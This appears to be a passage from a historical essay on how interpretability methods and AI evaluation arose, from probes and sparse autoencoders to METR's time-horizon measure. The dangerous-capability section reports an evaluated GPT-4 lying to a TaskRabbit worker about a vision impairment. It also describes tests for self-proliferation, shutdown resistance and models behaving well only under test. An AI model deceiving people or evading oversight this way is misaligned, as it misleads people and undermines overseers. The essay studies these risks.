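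Language-processing researchers made probes popular between 2015 and 2018, using them to test layers for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. But Alain and Bengio developed the technique for image classifiers, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a model and hoped to use them to understand and debug networks. They attached probes to ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, and used each to identify the object in a photograph. The error rate was 99 percent on the raw input, 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last.

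This improvement comes from the layers putting information about the photograph into a more usable form. The pixels already contained all the information in the last layer, because a calculation can't create information about its input. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion printed as computer code, which wouldn't help someone who had to recognize the lion in time to run away.

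A successful probe is also weak evidence that training taught the network anything. In a test on handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights reduced a probe's error from 8 to 2 percent. Language-processing researchers had the same problem. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how many probing methods seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers responded by using better baselines and limiting the complexity of probes.

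The stated purpose of Bengio's 2016 paper on probes was to build better intuitions about neural networks and diagnose faults in them. Ten years later, he was a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey of whether understanding models makes them safer.

### Activation patching

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

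For example, a language model might read "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" and correctly predict "Anna". If the sentence instead ends with "and Anna gave a book to", the right answer is "Ben". Suppose the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Ben" is 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second. Researchers then rerun the second sentence, replacing one component's activations with those from the first. If the difference rises to 1.5, the patch has recovered (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3), or 75 percent, of the gap between the two sentences. If patching another component leaves the difference at −3, that component made no difference in this test.

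In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to find which neurons and other components of language models carried gender bias. This statistical method isolates the part of a cause's effect that passes through a chosen intermediate step. The same year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between inputs to test whether a model reasoned about negation the way a simple algorithm would. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had already combined probes with interventions in 2018.

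Activation patching is newer than the classical literature on AI risk, but it came from outside that literature. Vig and Geiger studied social bias and logical inference, and they took their ideas about causation from statistics and philosophy.

### Circuits

Visualization, probes and patching all start from a network's activations, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also tried to explain the weights. It proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper called all three claims speculative.

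Olah and colleagues took their main examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curves, each at a particular angle. To check this, they generated pictures that activated the neurons, examined photographs that activated them, and tested the neurons on artificial curves. They also rotated photographs, and as the neuron for one angle became less active, the neuron for the next angle became more active. Several of these tests are classic methods from visual neuroscience.

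The researchers then examined the weights that connect simpler curve detectors to more complete ones. The weights between one such pair form a 5-by-5 grid, with large positive values along a curve and small or negative values around it. The later neuron therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. As a further check, they set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

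A larger circuit recognizes dog heads. Over several layers, one group of neurons responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each group suppresses the other. A later neuron responds to both. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, regardless of which way the head faced.

The most original part of Olah and colleagues' work was explaining neurons through their weights. This approach also makes an explanation easier to refute, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. The evidence that different networks form the same circuits was much weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers but described this evidence as anecdotal.

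Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" during this project, partly to distinguish it from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, relate the word "mechanism" to an older tradition in philosophy and biology that explains a system by its parts, what they do and how they are organized.

*Zoom In* presents the work as natural science. It compares visualization to the early microscope and expresses hope for a kind of cell biology of neural networks. It doesn't mention AI risk, and none of its 44 references is on the subject. Its closest remark is that, if every network turned out to be different, researchers might have to concentrate on a few models "of particular societal importance".

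*Zoom In* thanks people with varied interests, including Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist whose work underlies the sparse autoencoder, and Evan Hubinger, who worked on AI risk. Its authors worked at OpenAI, whose founders had expressed concern about powerful AI. The essay is thus good evidence of where the authors' methods came from but weak evidence of all their reasons for using them.

### Superposition

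Some neurons in InceptionV1 responded to several unrelated things, which made the circuit analysis much harder. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons *polysemantic*. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

A circuit for cars suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One layer had a neuron that detected cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spread this feature over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, with little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

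In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that several members of the circuits team had joined, studied superposition in a network small enough to analyze completely. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give its equations:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The list *x* contains the strength of each feature. The network compresses *x* into a shorter list, *h*, and then uses *h* to approximate *x*. Each column of the table *W* is the direction that represents one feature. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

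If there are three features but *h* has only two numbers, the network can place the features 120 degrees apart, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then *h* is (1, 0). To read out a feature, the network multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. With *b* at zero, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU changes the negative values to 0, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are the original feature values.

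The method fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the network reads out 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for the three features, so it recovers features 1 and 2 at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the network recovers nothing.

Superposition suits features that are *sparse*, meaning rarely active. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a number each and ignore feature 3. If each feature is independently active 1 percent of the time, ignoring feature 3 causes an average squared error of 0.01, while superposition causes only about 0.00015. If each is active half the time, the errors are 0.5 and 0.56, so superposition is slightly worse.

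The example also shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. The second number in *h* goes up when feature 2 is active and down when feature 3 is active, so a researcher who examined only that neuron would find two unrelated meanings. Real networks can represent far more features this way, because a space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to one another.

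Superposition is a new form of Hinton's idea that many neurons represent a concept together. It remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that polysemantic neurons can form even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, so finding them doesn't prove that superposition is the cause.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, researchers need to find the directions that represent them. Neuroscientists had worked on a similar problem since the 1960s, when Horace Barlow proposed that the brain represents what it perceives with a small number of active cells. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns that could reproduce natural images using only a few at a time. The patterns they found closely matched the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Signal-processing researchers were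 developing similar methods, which they called *dictionary learning*. The dictionary is the set of patterns, and it may contain more patterns than the signal has dimensions.

A *sparse autoencoder* applies this idea to a model's activations *h*. It first calculates the strength of each feature, *z*, and then uses these strengths to rebuild the activations:

*z* = ReLU(*Ah* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz*

The columns of *D* are the directions in the dictionary. Training adjusts *A*, *b* and *D* to minimize a loss with two parts:

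*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|

The squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum of the absolute feature activations penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count doesn't change when an activation moves slightly, so its gradient would be zero and couldn't guide training. Developers usually fix the length of each column of *D* at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column, with no change in the autoencoder's output.

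The three features at 120 degrees show why training with this loss favors the right directions. When feature 2 is active, *h* is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains this direction can rebuild *h* perfectly with one activation of 1, so the penalty is λ. A dictionary made from the neurons' own axes can also rebuild *h* perfectly, but it needs activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ. The dictionary that matches the real feature therefore has the lower loss.

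The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the autoencoder's estimate *z* minimizes (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, so *z* is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Later versions reduce this shrinkage, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features.

Most of the method is older than 2016, and Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes already described sparse autoencoders as neural networks. Traditional dictionary learning solves a new optimization problem for each input, which would be too slow for a large language model, while a sparse autoencoder learns to calculate the features in one step. Researchers were also now decomposing the activations of another network instead of images. By 2024 they had extracted millions of features from large language models. Some of these features are unreliable,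 because autoencoders can learn duplicates and a specific feature can absorb part of a more general one.

### When AI safety became a stated purpose

Mechanistic interpretability gained an explicit safety purpose mainly after it moved from image classifiers to language models. Barez and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic paper by Adly Templeton and colleagues, which extracted features on a large scale, among many studies motivated by AI safety. Bereska and Gavves say a strong safety motivation is one of the things that distinguish the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call greater safety and trust its primary goal.

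Concern about AI risk motivates much of the recent work in mechanistic interpretability, but the field's methods came from research with other aims. Zeiler and Fergus wanted better image classifiers, Alain and Bengio wanted to diagnose faults in networks, and Olshausen and Field were studying vision. People concerned about AI risk later combined these methods and applied them to much larger models.

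Much of the later work in mechanistic interpretability tries to develop a procedure for inspecting an AI system to learn what it is trying to do, which Yudkowsky and colleagues lacked in 2010.

### From circuits to circuit tracing

The *transformer*, a neural network design from 2017, is the basis of most modern language models. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to this list. *Attention heads* copy information from one token's position to another, and blocks called *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) process the information at each position. Because each component adds its output to the stream, researchers can write the final result as a sum of contributions:

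*h*(final) = *h*(input) + the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs

Adding outputs in this way was not new in 2017. ResNet-50, the classifier that Alain and Bengio had probed, did the same.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, which help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Marsh Lane" and later "Marsh" again. One attention head records at the position of "Lane" that the previous word was "Marsh". When the model reaches the second "Marsh", another head finds that record and raises the probability of "Lane". The explanation depended on how two heads worked together, whereas earlier language-processing research had described individual heads.

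Researchers found early circuits in language models largely by hand. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *circuit tracing*, a method that automatically finds much of the circuit behind a single answer.

1. The researchers train *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input and so imitates the calculation. In the version used for circuit tracing, a feature can contribute to the output of several later layers.
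2. They run the model on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. For instance, if a feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to another feature has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 1.2.
3. They remove the connections that matter least and draw the rest as a graph.
4. They suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

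The sparse features come from the research tradition of Olshausen and Field. In 2015, Sebastian Bach and colleagues had already divided credit for an output among the parts that produced it, in their case the pixels of an image. The interventions are causal methods like those of 2018 to 2020. Replacing MLPs with transcoders was newer, and so was applying all these methods to a large language model.

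The graph describes an imitation of the model, so it can be wrong wherever the transcoders are inaccurate, which is why the interventions are important. The 2025 method also takes the attention patterns as given. It can trace information that a head moved from one word to another, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to the first word.

### The six orientations of 2026

Barez and colleagues divide current research in the field into six major orientations with different aims. Each orientation combines older and newer ideas.

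| Orientation | Aim | Older than 2016 | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve practical safety problems without a full explanation | Linear classifiers, arithmetic on word vectors | Changing a language model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations |
| Ambitious | Explain a model's computation completely | Sparse coding | Automatic circuit discovery, increasingly strict causal tests |
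| Developmental | Explain how structure forms during training | Comparing features at different stages of training | Measures of a model's effective complexity |
| Across time | Predict and change what training produces | Comparing features at different stages of training | Forecasts of unsafe behavior, changes to the training process |
| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Expert systems that explained their decisions | Checking a model's reports against interventions |
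| Automated | Use AI to carry out the analysis | Dictionary learning | Language models that describe features and test the descriptions |

Pragmatic researchers often use *steering vectors*, directions they add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the idea partly to word2vec, a 2013 method that represented words as lists of numbers. Adding and subtracting these lists could express relationships between words, and steering applies similar arithmetic to a running model. Ambitious researchers doubt that such partial methods can rule out hidden failures, though Barez and colleagues note that a complete explanation requires very large resources and is sometimes infeasible for the largest models.

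Research on how models develop during training has a clear precedent in Zeiler and Fergus, who recorded the same features at eight points in training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, but the upper layers needed 40 to 50. Current researchers add mathematical tools for identifying sudden changes, which they want to use as early warnings so they can intervene before a model learns something harmful.

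Automated interpretability depends much more on recent progress in AI. In a 2023 procedure, one language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "Python code that opens files". Another model uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. If the predictions match the real activations, the description gets a high score. This replaces a person's judgment with a measurable test, but a regular mistake by the describing model can affect thousands of descriptions.

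Introspective interpretability has perhaps the least in common with the founding papers. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could explain its decisions by reporting which of its explicit rules it had used. Language models have no such list of rules, so researchers train them to describe their own goals or internal states in ordinary language, on the hypothesis that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders can't easily recover. The evidence is mixed. In some experiments, models detected when researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. In another, models predicted the randomness setting used to generate their own text no better than the setting used for other models' text.

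## Founding documents of AI evaluation

AI evaluation has no single founding paper, because people built its parts for different reasons. American defense officials wanted proof that the research they funded was improving speech recognition. Psychologists wanted to know what their tests of intelligence and anxiety measured. Fairness researchers wanted to hold companies accountable for products that worked badly for some of the public. Dangerous-capability evaluation, which dates from about 2022, began with fear of an AI catastrophe, but its founders borrowed heavily from this earlier work.

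### Shared tasks

*Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) defines a *shared task* as a challenge in which teams of researchers submit systems to solve a specific task. The method grew out of distrust of speech recognition research. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs, whose opinion mattered to funders, complained that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, with eventually answering this distrust. From the mid-1980s they promoted what Jelinek called the Common Task Framework. DARPA paid for the competitions, and NIST, the US standards agency, ran many of them.

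A typical competition worked as follows.

1. The organizers defined a task and gave every team the same training data, with the right answers.
2. They kept a separate set of test data secret until the competition.
3. Each team ran its system on the test data and sent in the output.
4. A neutral body scored all the output with the same formula, and the teams met to compare methods.

For speech recognition the formula was the word error rate:

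(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "the ship left port at noon" and a speech recognition system writes "the sheep left port noon", the transcript has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, an error rate of 33 percent. A funder who knows nothing about speech recognition can see whether that rate falls from year to year.

In the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions that began in 1987, systems had to extract facts from naval messages and later from news reports about terrorism. The organizers used two measures that had long been used to test search systems, according to *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)*. *Recall* is the share of the right answers that the system finds, and *precision* is the share of its answers that are right. If the reports describe 100 attacks and the system lists 80,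 of which 60 are real, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 75 percent. A system that listed everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

The approach spread slowly. Language-generation researchers still had no standard way of testing their systems in 2000, and *NLG Evaluation* (2026) dates their move to standard techniques and shared tasks to about 2010. The *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, from the 1990s, raised early doubts about what the scores meant, observing that contests which score only the final output to some degree reward tricks that work for one task and nowhere else.

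The founders of the shared-task method wanted comparable results and a way to steer research. They weren't thinking about AI risk, but safety evaluators later needed two of their rules, the hidden test and the neutral scorer.

### From ImageNet to language benchmarks

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009 because they thought existing collections of photographs were too small and too narrow for computers to learn from. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings started by psychologists at Princeton, and paid online workers to check the labels. An annual contest using ImageNet began in 2010, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

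The organizers of the ImageNet contest only wanted better image recognition. AlexNet's winning margin in 2012 persuaded many vision researchers to switch to neural networks, and AlexNet became one of safety research's first subjects. Szegedy and colleagues found small changes to images that made it misclassify them, and Zeiler and Fergus visualized the features it had learned.

Language researchers also adopted hidden tests marked by a neutral scorer. In 2018 Alex Wang, Samuel Bowman and colleagues combined nine existing tests into GLUE, which gave each system a single average score. They wanted to reward systems that could apply knowledge of language from one task to another. Models passed the human score in about a year, so the team released a harder version. Many later benchmarks dropped the hidden test and the neutral scorer. Developers download the questions with their answers and report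 their own results. Because the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data.

### Test theory

A benchmark score is an estimate, and psychologists have studied the errors in such estimates since the early twentieth century. Charles Spearman, who wanted to measure intelligence, argued in 1904 that chance errors in testing hide the true relationship between abilities. In the theory that grew from his work, an observed score is a true score plus an error, and the tester must estimate the size of the error.

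For a test with right and wrong answers, a standard formula from statistics gives a first estimate:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

Here *p* is the share of right answers and *N* is the number of questions. If a model gets 400 out of 500 right, *p* is 0.8 and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the 500 questions are a random sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, the model's score on the full set probably lies between 76.5 and 83.5 percent. A second model that gets 410 right is ahead by 2 points, but it may not be better, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if the two scores are independent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

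The formula assumes that every answer is a separate piece of evidence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed software tests in which each AI system attempted a task several times. All the attempts at a task had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the attempts had been independent. In an extreme case, if a developer asked a model 100 questions five times each and each question's result was the same all five times, the 500 answers would contain no more information than 100, and the standard error would be 4 points.

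### Construct validity

A small standard error doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. An employer can check a typing test by watching people type at work, but there is no agreed measure of anxiety to check an anxiety test against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem in 1955, after a committee of the American Psychological Association had tried to set standards for psychological tests. They used the term construct validity for whether such a test measures what it is meant to measure. In their account, a tester states what the theory of anxiety predicts and checks whether the scores agree. The theory might predict, for example, that scores rise before surgery and fall after treatment.

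Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a test should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same trait than with measures of different traits. If scores on an anxiety test mostly follow reading ability, the test mostly measures reading. The same objection applies to safety benchmarks when their scores mostly follow general capability.

Machine-learning researchers took up construct validity largely through work on fairness. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought it from the quantitative social sciences in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which showed that some disputes about biased algorithms are about what a number measures. For instance, a model meant to predict crime may learn from arrest records, which also depend on where the police patrol.

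### Audits

An audit tests a product that is already in use, usually without its maker's help. Social scientists had long audited landlords and employers by sending them applicants who differed only in race or sex. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru applied the idea to commercial AI in *Gender Shades* (2018). Buolamwini had found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask, and she and Gebru wanted companies to be accountable for such failures.

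In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and recorded each person's skin type and sex. Each product misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

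A single average can hide a large gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a product is tested on 1,000 photographs, 900 from a group with a 1 percent error rate and 100 from a group with a 35 percent error rate. It makes 9 + 35 = 44 mistakes and can be advertised as 95.6 percent accurate.

When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of them. These results are some of the clearest evidence that publicizing an evaluation changed products, although the companies might have made some of the improvements anyway.

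### Broad evaluation

By 2022 developers were testing language models on so many different benchmarks that their results were hard to compare. HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, tested 30 models under the same conditions. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios. The Stanford team raised this to 96 percent. In each scenario they measured accuracy and, where possible, six other properties, including bias, toxicity and resistance to small changes in the input. They wanted to make a quickly spreading technology more transparent, and HELM reported results on fairness researchers' concerns alongside the benchmark scores.

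Testing this broadly is expensive, and as costs rose, evaluation depended more on who was willing to pay for it. A researcher could run GLUE's tests on a laptop in a few hours. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running HELM once on the models of 2022 at $38,000 for access to commercial models, plus 20,000 hours on specialized chips, even though two companies let HELM's team use their models for free.

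### Benchmark authors with safety motives

Some benchmarks that look like ordinary language research came from people worried about AI risk. The best known is MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Hendrycks and colleagues presented it as a way to test models' knowledge and find their blind spots, and a historian who read only the paper would group it with ordinary language benchmarks such as GLUE.

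A month earlier, Hendrycks and several of the same colleagues had released ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments that they described as a step toward AI aligned with human values. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the *ARCHES* report on human extinction, was also an author. In 2022, Hendrycks argued that machine-learning research advances on problems that have good measures, so people who care about safety should create them. He thought that an algorithm developed for AI safety in the late 2000s would probably be useless by then, while a dataset might still be useful.

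TruthfulQA (2021) has a more direct connection to classical AI-risk writing, because two of its three authors, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Its 817 questions are designed to draw out false answers based on common misconceptions. The best model tested answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models were generally less truthful. GPQA (2023), by David Rein and colleagues, contains science questions so hard that skilled people from other fields got only 34 percent right, even with full web access. Rein's team wanted material for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

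Concern about AI risk therefore entered evaluation before the term "dangerous capability" came into use. But researchers with this concern used familiar test formats, mostly multiple-choice exams, and couldn't control how others used the results. Developers soon quoted MMLU and GPQA scores to advertise their models' capabilities.

### Dangerous-capability evaluation

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to work on the risk that advanced AI would pursue the wrong goals. In 2022 it set up ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes, to test whether language models could do dangerous things. The team later became an independent nonprofit and took the name METR in late 2023.

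The Alignment Research Center tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to see whether it could survive and spread without human help. The researchers gave the model tools for running programs and tried it on tasks such as obtaining resources and copying itself. In one episode, it needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and, when the worker asked whether it was a robot, replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers found that the version they tested couldn't yet replicate on its own.

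*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a general plan for this kind of testing. Its 21 authors, who included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centers. They defined extreme risks by scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and noted that very few existing evaluations addressed risks that large.

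Shevlane and colleagues propose pairing dangerous-capability evaluations with *alignment evaluations*, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. They list nine kinds of dangerous capability, including finding weaknesses in computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes, earns money and runs copies of itself. An alignment evaluation might check whether a model resists being shut down or seeks power. Omohundro predicted much of this behavior in 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot, but Shevlane and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and later for it.

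"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) predicted that alignment would be harder to test than capabilities, because a model may say that it doesn't object to being shut down and still act differently when it has a real opportunity to prevent it. The paper therefore proposed a cautious rule that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it has the wrong goals.

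Shevlane and colleagues took their question and motive from AI-risk writing, but most of their method came from elsewhere. They presented their proposal as an extension of an existing toolbox, citing HELM as an example of its contents. They compared evaluation to the testing of food, drugs, airliners and cars, and cited Raji's work in calling for independent auditors. They also hoped that reports of alarming behavior would stimulate research, as early findings of gender and racial bias had done for fairness. Some of the dangers they foresaw were already familiar. A developer might train a model to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests, so they suggested that evaluators keep some tests private, a practice NIST had used in the 1980s.

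Bostrom's treacherous turn was a less familiar problem in product testing, since a drug can't recognize a clinical trial and behave well on purpose.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, described METR's best-known method, which measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. Their reasons include the possibility that capable AI could develop weapons or copy itself beyond human control. They took the idea from a 2023 post by Richard Ngo, and they mention similar concepts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra now works at METR, as she mentions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). All three wrote about advanced AI and its risks a generation after the classical authors, so classical AI-risk writing influenced the method indirectly.

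The original study used 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. They ranged from recognizing a file type, which takes a person a few seconds, to projects that take many hours.

1. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, its researchers estimated how long a person would need.
2. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
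3. METR fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

The curve has the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂*h* − log₂*t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the system's time horizon, *t* is the time a person needs and β is the slope. Because the logarithms are to base 2, the difference between them counts how many times the task length has doubled. Suppose the horizon is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and *p* is 1 / (1 + 3.32), or about 23 percent.

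| Time a person needs | Doublings from 60 minutes | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 1 | 35% |
| 240 minutes | 2 | 23% |
| 480 minutes | 3 | 14% |

With the same slope, the system reaches an 80 percent success rate only on tasks that take about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real systems.

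The curve comes from *item response theory*, which Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and others developed for human tests in the 1950s and 1960s. In its simplest version, a person's chance of answering a question depends on their ability minus the question's difficulty, and statisticians estimate both from the pattern of answers. Kwa and colleagues say this theory inspired their method, with one change. They used human working time as a task's difficulty, so a system's ability is expressed in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point to a precedent in education, the Lexile Framework for reading, which also ties scores from item response theory to an outside scale.

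In the 2025 study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

### What the time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every two-hour task, nor does it mean that the system works for two hours.

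How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. One repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. AI performance matched the contractors' times better, so the horizon is closer to the work of a capable newcomer than to that of an experienced employee. The horizon also varies with the kind of work, and METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

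Nguyen and Fithian asked whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is a question of construct validity. Across all 228 tasks in METR's later version, they are, but the relationship almost disappears for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore made a much smaller advance than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The human times may be part of the reason. METR's staff watched recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes and found that people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

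METR's trend has held up better than its estimates for individual systems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could change a system's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

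A more basic difficulty is that the best AI systems can now do most of the tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended.

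### Calls for a science of evaluation

Dissatisfaction with benchmarks has led researchers back to the fields evaluation came from. Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI evaluation should become a science, with testable hypotheses and instruments that improve over time, drawing on lessons from transport, aerospace, medicine and the history of measurement. Car makers and regulators first blamed crashes on drivers. As deaths rose, they began to measure how well a car protects the people inside and later, in Europe, how badly it injures pedestrians. Each new measure changed what counted as a safe car. Early thermometers gave different readings, and scientists learned more about temperature itself by working to make the readings consistent.

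Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it. They use misinformation to show what the other evaluations miss. Testers can check whether a model's statements are true from its output alone. But they need experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes the false ones, and studies of social media and other systems to learn how far those statements spread.

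In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) call the evaluation of generative AI "a social science measurement challenge". Words like "reasoning" and "fairness" mean different things to different people, so a developer who goes straight from the word to a list of questions picks one disputed meaning without noticing. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) focus on the missing step of defining the concept explicitly in measurable terms. This takes a great deal of expert effort, so they built two AI tools to help.

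How much evaluation work AI can take over is still uncertain. METR's November update included a task that required models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

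## What counts of papers and co-authors show

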